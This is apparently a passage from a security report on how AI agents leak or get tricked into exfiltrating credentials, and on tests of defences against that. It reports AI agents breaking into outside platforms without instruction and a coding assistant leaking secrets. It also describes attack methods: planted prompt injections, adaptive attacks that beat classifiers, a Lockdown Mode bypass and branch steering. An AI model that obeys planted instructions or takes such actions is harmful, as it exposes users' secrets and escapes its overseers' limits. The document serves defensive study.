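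The two sides also describe the speed differently. Anthropic says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the purchased tools. Both accounts can be true if Cathedral counted its "12 hours" from that point, but the figure then covers only the last stage of a longer effort.

Anthropic's spokesperson told the Post that the company's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before the report arrived, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). It is unclear from the statement how much of the activity the monitoring missed. Anthropic has found no sign that anyone else used the flaws.

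Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft at the Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, Stamos considered the findings significant and said that outside applications connected to a company's systems are a hard problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His assessment seems fair, and it also applies to Salesloft's customers. Cathedral has not named the suppliers or the flaws, so other companies that use the same software cannot check his judgement or whether they are exposed.

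### Planted instructions in the wild

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to use against AI agents. This suggests that interest in the technique extends beyond researchers. To steal anything with these tools, criminals would still need to find a target whose agent meets all three of Willison's conditions.

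The clearest case of planted instructions outside a test came from a large company. In early December 2026 a developer using an AI agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool began to get errors in place of normal answers. Some of the errors contained about 7,000 characters of English addressed to the agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents With Requests for Sensitive Local* (2026) Data lists what the text asked for:

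- the computer's login name and the email address attached to the developer's code
- its public network address and, where relevant, its cloud provider and region
- the agent's name and model, and the address of the code repository
- the agent's task, operating instructions, limits and tools

The list contains no passwords or keys. But operating instructions can be confidential, and a list of an agent's tools can help an attacker, as it did in Zenity's test of Copilot Studio.

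The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and confirmed that the answers carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. The answers appeared only when a request contained the exact string the official tool uses to identify itself. This is good evidence that the service produced the text, although it comes from one machine and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

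Alibaba Cloud then acknowledged the practice. It said an unusually high rate of calls had triggered a security measure meant to tell suspicious automated traffic from normal use, and that it would no longer send such measures as prompts. This does not fully explain what the developer saw, because a single request was enough to bring up the text. The earlier heavy use may have caused the account to be flagged, but Alibaba Cloud has not said so.

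There is no evidence that any agent sent the information, and the company has not said whether it received any. Advice to connect agents only to trusted sources would not have helped, because the instructions came from the official service over a properly secured connection. A rule against sending local data to addresses the user had not approved would have worked regardless of who wrote the instructions.

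### Few attacks or poor detection

None of these cases is a confirmed theft by indirect prompt injection, and nobody has reported a theft through the Copilot flaws either.

| Incident | Who established the facts | Victims | What the attackers obtained | Main unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salesloft Drift | Google | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | Customer records, credentials in them, a little email | How many of the credentials worked |
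| Nx | Nx's maintainers, Wiz and GitGuardian | Over 1,700 users, then at least 480 accounts | Over 2,000 working credentials and 6,700 private repositories | Who copied the data while it was public |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | A handful of about 30 targets | Credentials, account data and internal information | The victims' names and the amount of data |
| Cathedral (authorised test) | Cathedral, with partial confirmation from Anthropic | One | Access to salaries, transcripts, messages and customer contacts | The flawed software |
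| Alibaba Cloud | One developer, then the company | None shown | Nothing shown | Whether any agent complied |

Confirmed cases may be scarce because thieves have had easier options. The tokens from Drift worked on hundreds of companies without anyone having to persuade a model, and the Nx malware's ordinary code worked far better than the agents it called on. Google Cloud's breakdown of how intruders first got into cloud systems, in cases its investigators handled in the second half of 2025, includes phone and email phishing, compromised suppliers, stolen credentials, insiders, misconfigured systems and software flaws, but not prompt injection.

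That list of ways to break in is weaker evidence than it looks. It is poorly suited to thefts in which an assistant sends a file to an outsider, because the outsider never gets a login. Investigators also see only the cases that someone noticed.

Companies often do not notice these thefts. After the Nx compromise, Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations whose data was in public repositories, and the vast majority had not known. The malware had posted the data under employees' accounts, which the companies' logs did not cover. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that AI systems it was testing had broken into three outside companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026) reports that the break-ins had gone undetected. A theft through planted text could be even harder to spot, because the data can leave without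 crossing the company's network, as in ShadowLeak.

Thieves sometimes reveal themselves, however, by demanding money. Google Cloud's investigators saw signs of extortion in 28% of their cases. If thieves who use planted text extort their victims equally often, and investigators trace one in ten of those extortion cases to the agent (an invented figure), each theft would have a 2.8% chance of being identified as prompt injection. The chance that none would be identified is about 24% after 50 thefts, 6% after 100, and practically zero after 1,000.

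On these assumptions, the small number of confirmed cases is evidence against there having been thousands of thefts, but there could have been dozens. It provides almost no evidence about espionage, because spies do not reveal their thefts by demanding a ransom. Google Cloud describes one group that kept its access to a victim for over two years and another that went unnoticed for at least 18 months, both using conventional methods.

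Theft by planted text was probably uncommon up to 2025 because criminals had cheaper methods, though a few careful thefts could have gone unrecorded. The new criminal tools may make such theft more common. AI providers are in the best position to detect it. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 by monitoring its own service, and other providers could search their stored logs for requests that match attacks on a flaw they have just fixed. They would need to publish how far back the logs go as well as how many victims they found, because finding none in two years of logs is much stronger evidence than finding none in one month.

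## Accidental leaks and tests with planted credentials

An agent can expose credentials without anyone attacking it. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's variables instead and leaked HR tokens and working passwords for live systems. It also repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

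TechRadar published the story on 22 November 2026 and tagged it with the security company NordLayer and its product AI Scout, so NordLayer probably compiled the underlying report. The headline also relies on the assistant's admission, which is weaker evidence than a record of the commands it ran, because models can be wrong about what they have done.

### How a password leaves the machine

An agent that needs the address of a test database may print the whole configuration file instead of looking up that one setting. Printing the file takes a single command and works even if the agent doesn't know the setting's name. Every setting in the file then enters the model's context, including any passwords. This usually sends the passwords outside the company, because most models run on a provider's servers. Agent software commonly resends the conversation at each step, so reading the file once can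 send the passwords dozens of times.

Passwords that an agent reads can end up in the provider's logs, a saved transcript, a message to a colleague or a commit (a saved change to a code repository). The same leak is likely to recur if the agent starts each session afresh, because it has no record that somebody objected when it read the same data the day before.

Agents can go much further even without an attacker. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had directed them to.

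### Credentials saved by an approval button

Claude Code asks the developer before it runs a command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approved command in a settings file in the project's folder, often word for word. Any password in the command is saved too, and the developer can end up publishing the file with the rest of the project.

The application security company Apiiro found over 104,000 copies of this file in public GitHub repositories, according to InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026). Of these, 1,122 contained real secrets. Counting those in other files and older versions of the projects, Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories, including database passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Secrets also turned up in transcripts of chats with agents, according to InfoQ's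 *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026).

Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saves the full approved command in a project file by default. Anthropic's documentation advises developers not to add the file to a repository, but nothing in the repository excludes it automatically. People had reported the problem as early as August 2025, and many of those reports did not lead to a fix. In November 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code's development, said the team was considering changes to how permissions work and a built-in scan for secrets.

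In 263 repositories, the agent or its GitHub automation committed the secrets. In most of the others, a person presumably published the file without looking inside.

Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. A scanner that only reads text can search a settings file for strings that resemble keys, but it would miss a password in a screenshot.

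### How much an agent could find

| Where the researchers looked | What they found | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 104,000 public copies of Claude Code's local settings file (Apiiro) | 1,122 copies with a secret | 1.1% of the copies |
| Public repositories with leaks linked to Claude Code (GitGuardian) | 31,088 distinct secrets in 23,276 repositories | 17% of the secrets worked when found |
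| MCP configuration files on public GitHub (GitGuardian) | 24,008 distinct secrets | 9% of the secrets were valid |
| Incidents across code and workplace tools (GitGuardian) | Incidents that began entirely outside code repositories | 28% of the incidents |

Only Apiiro's figure measures how likely a given file is to contain a secret. GitGuardian's total for Claude Code is about 12 times Apiiro's, but InternetUA does not report how many files GitGuardian examined, so the difference could come from a wider search or a looser definition of a secret. Of the secrets GitGuardian counted, 5,343 still worked.

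At Apiiro's rate, a company with 500 such settings files would expect about five to contain a secret, and an agent that can search all 500 needs to find only one. The rate may well be higher in the company's private projects than in public ones, since GitGuardian found credentials far more often in internal repositories.

The evidence on workplace documents is thinner. The 28% is a share of incidents, not of messages or pages, so it shows that Slack, Jira and Confluence are worth searching but not how many passwords an assistant would find in, say, 10,000 Slack messages.

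### How a decoy credential works

Counts like these measure how many credentials are exposed, but not whether anyone takes them. To find out, researchers plant decoy credentials, also called canaries, which no legitimate person or program has any reason to use. They put each decoy in only one place and record every attempt to use it. Companies can also plant decoys to alert them when credentials are stolen.

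AWS keys make good decoys because researchers can attach a real key to an empty account and log everything done with it. ai.rud.is (2026) describes keys that attackers stole from honeypots, which are servers set up to attract intruders. AWS answered when the thieves asked whose key they had, which made the key look genuine, but it refused all other requests. One thief's machine tried to use Amazon's hosted language models ten seconds after the key was created. Another operator made 34 requests in one second to check sending limits for email and text messages. Those 34 requests came from different IP addresses than the thefts, so the address that uses a decoy may not belong to whoever stole it.

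### Two million prompts

From July to November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos used decoys to test what happens to prompts after a customer sends them. The team sent about two million prompts, each with its own web addresses and fake secrets, to widely used AI services. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists AWS keys, server names and passwords among the fake secrets. Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

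The study mainly covered inference providers, which run models and answer customers' requests. A customer may reach one through a router such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains how Dragos mapped these routes. Each request contained the URL of an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Dragos also sent slightly broken requests, which made each router pass back the error message from the next system along. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

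Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from three providers, which it has not named. None of the providers knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, attackers took about 200 AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in one request to one provider, during a few short periods in late October.

That is roughly one stolen key for every 10,000 prompts in the study, but the average is misleading because the attackers took every request Dragos sent to that provider in those periods. A customer who used the provider then would probably have had every request stolen. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dragos's view that the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too.

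The attackers tested some keys within hours. They listed stored files, searched for more credentials, and tried to switch on Amazon's hosted models and create new users to keep their access. These steps took tens of thousands of requests to AWS. On 1 November, the attackers began using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, but only to confirm that keys they already held still worked.

Some of the stolen requests in the other two breaches carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which tells the provider not to store a prompt after processing it. In the largest breach, some stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers copied requests as they arrived, before any retention setting could take effect. That inference fits the pattern, but nobody has confirmed it, and doing so would require the provider's records.

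### Resellers and a leaked key

Dragos also found leaks that needed no break-in. On an open marketplace for AI inference, sellers offered models at the lowest price, turned on logging and kept the prompts. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to a server as its administrator. A router had been forwarding some traffic to the marketplace without disclosing it, so customers could have reached these sellers without choosing to. Its operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

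OpenRouter announced on 22 November, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). Dragos's tests had found no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter removed some of the endpoints as a precaution, so not all 125 are proven failures. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three dropped providers are the three that attackers had breached.

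OpenRouter also links to a notice from the provider Together AI, whose leak began with an agent. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, gives the sequence:

1. Together AI collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mostly on four days in June and July 2026, and kept them in a private repository.
2. Its coding agent, working on a public project, committed a credential that opened the private repository.
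3. An outsider found the credential and downloaded the samples.
4. The outsider tried out secrets from the prompts, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. The samples included five decoys that security researchers had planted.

The researchers were probably from Dragos. One accidental commit exposed any credentials the customers had put in those prompts, and the customers could not have prevented this by securing their own repositories. Criminals seem to have noticed that such material is valuable. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites claims on underground forums that attackers may take AI prompts as a by-product of other thefts, though forum boasts are weak evidence that they do.

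### What the use of a decoy proves

A visit to a planted web address proves only that some system read the address. Dragos reports that one unnamed Chinese AI lab fetched the addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. For prompts marked as no data collection or Zero Data Retention, the share was about two thirds. The reason for these fetches could be theft, training or a security check. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted addresses from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax has switched this mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed, and that Dragos also saw large US providers fetch addresses after a request.

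A system can open an address automatically without keeping the prompt, but Dragos has better evidence that the unnamed lab kept at least one. Someone posted a planted address in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the address, so the rest must have come from a stored copy. The people who opened it may have been staff investigating the complaint, in which case the lab broke a retention promise but did not steal anything.

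An attempt to log in with a decoy key is stronger evidence, because somebody had to extract the key and try it. But a single request to identify the key's owner could come from a security scanner checking whether a leaked key still works. Such a scanner would have no reason to try to create new users, as the attackers in the largest breach did.

Testers also need to be able to tell from the decoy where the leak happened. Sending each key only once, to one provider, narrows the search, but an unidentified system on the route could have copied the key before it reached the provider. The source is clearest when the provider finds the theft in its own logs, as Together AI apparently did.

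A decoy that nobody uses proves very little. Suppose a thief copies 1% of a provider's requests at random and tries one key in ten. Each decoy then has a 0.1% chance of being used, and the chance that at least one of n decoys reveals the thief is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

or 63% for 1,000 decoys and 95% for 3,000. A thief who copies everything for an hour and then stops would escape a tester who sent all 3,000 on another day, so it helps to spread the decoys over months, as Dragos did. A spy who reads the prompts and never tries the keys would escape however many decoys the tester sent. Dragos's three breaches are therefore a minimum for the services it tested.

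Dragos wrote the prompts itself and put a secret in every one, so its study does not measure how often employees' agents send passwords to a provider. A company could measure that by scanning its own outgoing prompts for passwords and dividing the number it finds by the number of sessions.

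## Tests of defences

A decoy reveals a theft only after someone has taken the credential. Companies can also try to stop the theft at each of the five stages of the attack chain, or design the whole agent so that planted text cannot steer it. Researchers usually judge such defences by the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes. Many use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks in which some of the text the agent reads contains planted instructions.

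### Entry: classifiers, marking and training

Companies can screen incoming text with a classifier, mark outside text (spotlighting) so the model can tell it apart from the user's request, or use a model trained to ignore planted instructions. Prompt sandwiching, a method related to marking, repeats the user's request after the outside text.

All these methods do well against fixed attacks and badly against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, some designed to stop planted text and others to stop misuse by the user. Its automated attackers tried a text on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write better versions. On AgentDojo, this raised the attack success rate against marking and sandwiching from as low as 1% to over 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model, the rate rose from 2% to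 96%. The attackers also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three classifiers, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% against a fourth, PIGuard.

One of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a check required before the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not help against such a text, because the text does not contradict the request. Another successful text looked like a note about company policy on rescheduling meetings. As with the EchoLeak email, a classifier strict enough to remove it would also remove genuine notes.

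These are worst-case figures. The attackers had ample computing power and could see from the classifiers' confidence scores how close each attempt had come. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker, who learned only whether an attack had worked and had six rounds to improve it. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate was 52.4% without a defence, 28.0% with PIGuard and 15.4% with a classifier from the company Protect AI. The fixed attacks had succeeded 0% of the time against PIGuard and 7.2% against the Protect AI classifier. Classifiers therefore stop many attacks by someone who makes a modest effort, but fewer than tests with fixed attacks suggest.

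PIGuard and the Protect AI classifier also lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. Marking disrupts ordinary tasks much less. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o under attack completed 61% of its tasks with no defence, 32% with a classifier and 66% with marking.

A newer method uses a language model to find and delete the planted instructions. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that one such defence, PromptArmor (which shares its name with the security company), reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 7.5% while the agent still completed 90% of its tasks. The agent completed 40% of them with an equally secure conventional classifier. All the attack rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test cases, so PromptArmor probably reduced the number of successful attacks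 from seven to three.

How well a classifier works also depends on how fully the user specifies the task. Ma and colleagues' attacker succeeded against PIGuard 17% of the time when the user had specified every detail of the action, and 54% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document or to-do list said. In the latter tasks, the planted text can pass as one more item on the list. Only 24 of the 389 attack cases were of this kind, so the 54% is a rough estimate.

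### Search: permissions, hidden credentials and approval

A hijacked agent can search only what its permissions allow. A company can fix these permissions in advance, for example by limiting a coding agent to one repository, or let software narrow them for each request. Progent, which Ma and colleagues also tested, works out from the user's request which tools the agent needs and blocks the rest. With GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the attack success rate from 52.4% to 7.7% and lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points.

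Progent did much worse on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks involving GitHub, shopping and everyday errands. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of these tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. When a user leaves the choice of action to the agent, software cannot easily predict which tools the agent will need, so Progent often allows only tools that read data. A hijacked agent could still find a password but would have trouble sending it anywhere.

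Another defence lets the agent use a credential without seeing it. For instance, the agent sends a database query to a separate service, which adds the password, runs the query and returns only the result. Planted instructions then cannot extract the password from the model's context, just as they cannot extract ChatGPT's connector tokens. But a hijacked agent can still request the wrong data through the service, and the service does not protect credentials in emails or files that the agent can read.

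User approval requires a person to authorise an agent's use of a system. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted how often this interrupts people. When an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini had to ask before every action with consequences, it needed about 48 approvals for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Without any approvals, it completed only 24% of the tasks.

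Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user would refuse any action that came from planted text. That is optimistic, given how many testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. Kolluri's team acknowledges that frequent approval requests wear people down, and their remedy is to ask less often.

### Collection: a probe, decoys and a running total

Once a password is in the model's context, a filter on the agent's output has to recognise the password to block it. An attacker can prevent that by having the model encode the password or reveal it a little at a time. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) combines three detectors that address these problems.

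The first is a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe looks at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. The activations at the password itself would be useless if the password came before the planted text, because these models compute each activation only from the text up to that point. In each of the last quarter of the model's layers, the probe measures how far the activations are from those for harmless prompts:

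D = √( Σᵢ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / (σᵢ² + 0.001) ),

where zᵢ is an activation and μᵢ and σᵢ² are its mean and variance over 500 harmless prompts. A small neural network then combines the distances into a verdict.

On Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, the probe ranked an attack above a harmless prompt 99.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the best text-only detector. The probe also worked on encodings that were not in its training data, probably because it examines the model before the model writes anything.

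Chauhan and Revankar used existing benchmark attacks and knew where in the prompt the credentials were. Unlike Nasr and colleagues, who let an attacker optimise texts against classifiers, they did not test their probe this way, so its success rate against such an attacker is unknown. The probe also requires access to the model's activations, which customers of hosted models such as ChatGPT do not have.

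For the second detector, Chauhan and Revankar planted decoy credentials in the model's context and kept the real ones in the software that runs the tools. They generated the decoys from character patterns in each type of credential, so that a thief could not pick them out by their format. They then used harmless examples to set the threshold for the scanner that looks for decoys in the output. The threshold is valid only while later text resembles those examples.

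If the context contains m real credentials and k decoys, and the thief takes one at random, the chance of detection is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β),

where β is the scanner's miss rate. With two real credentials, eight decoys and a miss rate of 1%, that is 79%. If all the real credentials are out of the model's sight, it rises to 99%. It can fall to zero if something in the text shows which credential is real, such as a colleague's message about the password that works.

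In a test on public benchmarks, a scanner that looked only for decoys caught 30% of the attacks with no false alarms. All the detectors together, including a probe, caught 94% and raised a false alarm on 1.8% of harmless prompts. A company with 10,000 harmless requests a day would get about 180 false alarms, so staff would soon stop investigating each one. A customer of a hosted model would have to run the system without the probe, which reduced the share of attacks caught to 71% and the false alarm rate to 0.8%.

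The third detector keeps a running total of how much information about the secrets has leaked during a conversation. After each reply, a small neural network tries to pick the real secrets out of 17 candidates, 16 of them false. The reply scores about zero if it gives nothing away, since the network can only guess, and the score approaches log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits, if the reply identifies the secrets. In the main test, the limit was 10 bits for the whole conversation. The system removes suspicious parts of the reply at 90% of the limit and blocks the reply at 100%.

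Suppose planted instructions make an agent reveal a six-digit login code one digit at a time. Each digit has ten possible values and carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If the network estimates this correctly, the total grows as follows:

| Reply | Digits written so far | Running total (bits) | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3.32 | None |
| 2 | 2 | 6.64 | None |
| 3 | 3 | 9.97 | Remove suspicious parts |
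| 4 | 4 | 13.29 | Block the reply |

The thief gets two digits, or three if cleaning the third reply fails, which leaves at least 1,000 possible codes. A filter that looked for six-digit numbers would have let every reply through.

The example also shows two ways to get around the total. A reply with the whole code carries 19.9 bits but can score at most 4.09, so this detector would let it through and the other two would have to catch it. A thief could also take two digits in each of three conversations, because the total resets for each conversation.

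Chauhan and Revankar tested the total on 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, which they wrote themselves. It detected the leak in 90% of them, on average at the ninth turn, and blocked no harmless conversation. The leaks it missed mostly came early in conversations that ended before the total reached the threshold. A conventional detector that judged each turn separately caught 12% of the leaks. With so small a sample, the total's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

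More seriously, the prototype checks the agent's written replies but not the data it puts into tool calls. In both ShadowLeak and the theft of customer records from Zenity's Copilot Studio replica, the agent sent data out through tool calls, so the decoy scanner and the running total would have missed both attacks. Chauhan and Revankar recommend applying the same checks to tool calls before they run.

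### Exit: address rules and Lockdown Mode

Rules that limit where data may go can work without detecting a planted instruction or a password, but attackers have bypassed them through approved domains and through links that complied with OpenAI's ban on altered addresses. Removing a channel altogether, as GitHub did with images in Copilot Chat, is more reliable, but users lose a feature.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes several channels at once. OpenAI announced this optional ChatGPT setting in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what it turns off:

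- live web browsing, which it replaces with saved copies of pages
- images from the web, and possibly all images in ordinary answers
- Deep Research and agent mode
- file downloads for data analysis
- network access for code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor

OpenAI says in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* that Lockdown Mode limits browsing to saved pages, so no live request leaves its network. AgentFlayer needed an image, ShadowLeak needed Deep Research and ZombieAgent needed live links, so Lockdown Mode should stop all three as the researchers built them. Willison (2026) thinks the design is good mainly because it enforces its limits with fixed rules rather than another AI model, which an attacker could also fool.

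Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company-managed workspaces, it does not automatically turn off connectors, so the administrator has to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises against any action that writes data where an attacker might see it, even in a trusted app. Posting to a public GitHub repository through a connector would be an example. OpenAI gives no figures for how many attacks the mode stops or how much legitimate work it prevents, but someone who relies on Deep Research would lose that tool.

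The security company Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can show a preview of a web page inside a chat, and it isolates the preview to stop it from contacting outside servers. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that content in the preview could open a window where those restrictions no longer applied. An attacker could use this to steal chat data, and in the desktop app the victim did not have to click anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

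Lockdown Mode blocked the exfiltration routes that OpenAI had listed, but the preview was a route missing from that list. Fixed rules therefore cover only the routes that their designers list. The model did not cause the failure, and better training would not have prevented it. However, a flaw of this kind can be repaired permanently, unlike a model's tendency to obey planted text.

### Reuse: expiry and alarms

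A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a leaked credential. Many leaked credentials stay valid for years, so companies could gain a lot from shortening lifetimes, although an automated thief may use a key within seconds. Short lifetimes give no protection while a hijacked agent is connected, because its software renews the token as needed.

Fake credentials planted as decoys in mailboxes and code can raise an alarm when a thief tries to use them, even if the thief encoded or split them while exfiltrating them, because they have to be restored before use. The company can then revoke the real credentials stored nearby.

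AgentDojo cannot measure either benefit because it counts an attack as successful once the agent has done what the attacker wanted, regardless of what the stolen data are worth afterwards.

### Designs that track where data came from

CaMeL and FIDES let planted text into the system but keep it away from decisions about which tools to call, rather than trying to recognise attacks. Both build on Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan the work and another read untrusted text.

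*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL does this. For example, an employee might ask an agent to send Ann a summary of a customer's latest email.

1. The planning model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program to fetch the email, summarise it and send the summary to Ann.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary.
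4. The software records that the summary came from the customer's email and checks the company's rules before sending it.

If the email contains an instruction to look for passwords, the second model may follow it, but the model has no search tool and the program has no search step. The customer can still write an email that makes the summary false.

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, is more flexible. Its planner works step by step and at first sees untrusted results as named placeholders. It can pass a placeholder to another tool or have a second model answer a question about the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer is unlikely to contain an instruction. The planner can also open the placeholder and read the text, but the software then treats the whole context as untrusted and blocks actions that require a trusted context.

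With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules off, and none against FIDES with its rules on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes with the rules on, but Costa and colleagues checked them by hand and excluded them because FIDES had blocked the action, the rules permitted it, or the attack had changed only some text. Excluding them seems reasonable, but it means the count of zero depends on which actions the company's rules forbid.

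The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completes some of the tasks that the rules would otherwise prevent, except in travel, where the rules allow most actions anyway. It still completes far fewer tasks than an agent without rules, though better models narrow the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

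Agents complete even fewer tasks with CaMeL. Ma and colleagues found that attacks against it succeeded less than 2% of the time on all five models they tried, but the agents completed only about a quarter to a half of their tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, and the agent completed 27.5% of its tasks. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL and found that it blocked every attack when its rules were on. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded, so separating the two models is not enough on its own.

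Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair because the secure agent must work without any approvals, while the ordinary agent would, in practice, keep asking for permission. When neither agent could ask, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks with o3-mini and the ordinary agent completed 24%. Their improved design, Prudentia, completed 59%.

Prudentia tells the planner what the rules are so that the planner can avoid breaking them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action, so an email with ten jobs in it requires one answer instead of ten. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed roughly half as many approvals as FIDES and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2%, compared with 75.7%). Each answer matters more, however, because a user who vouches for an email without noticing a planted eleventh job also authorises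 that job.

Results for another design, ROPE, suggest that strong rules need not reduce task completion so much. ROPE accepts a sensitive detail, such as a recipient's address, only if it can trace the detail back to the user. On the open-ended AgentDyn tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% with ROPE and 46.7% without it, and 2.9% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Four of ROPE's developers ran this test, so a result from another team would be more convincing.

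### Later criticism of CaMeL

Later studies found attacks that CaMeL's guarantee does not cover. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three cooperating agents its own CaMeL protection. One agent read planted text in a database and passed it on, correctly treating it as untrusted. But the last agent received that text as part of its instructions and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Across a larger set of tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had it. A version that keeps instructions and data separate when agents communicate reduced the success rate to zero. Protecting each agent separately did stop the attack from Naik and colleagues' study, though in only five trials.

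Agents that operate a computer through its screen need plans with branches, such as what to do if a login page appears. An attacker can use a fake button or other misleading content to send the agent down a harmful branch that the plan already allows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identified this problem in its own adaptation of CaMeL and called it branch steering. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built tasks to exploit it. Their attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against that adaptation, almost as often as against an ordinary agent (90.5%). Their defence, which fixes in advance the destinations and values each branch may use, stopped all the attacks and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness, but they tested it on tasks they had written themselves.

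*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that because CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, it is hard to prove before a program runs where its data can go. It recommends a stricter language, which would strengthen the guarantee but would not help when a user's request is too broad. Garby and colleagues found that, with CaMeL's rules turned off, an agent told to follow a file's instructions precisely wrote a program that did so, with a branch for every tool. They report that three other systems had trouble with much the same cases. When a user tells an agent to do whatever a document says, a record of where the text came from cannot show whether the user wanted the result.

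### Containment or steady hardening

Willison and Kolluri's team conclude from results like these that companies should assume an injection will sometimes succeed and limit what it can do. Nasr and colleagues' results support this conclusion, since every defence that relied on a model's judgement failed against a determined attacker. Rewording the planted text does not defeat these limits, so an attacker has to find a missing rule or a software flaw, as Check Point did.

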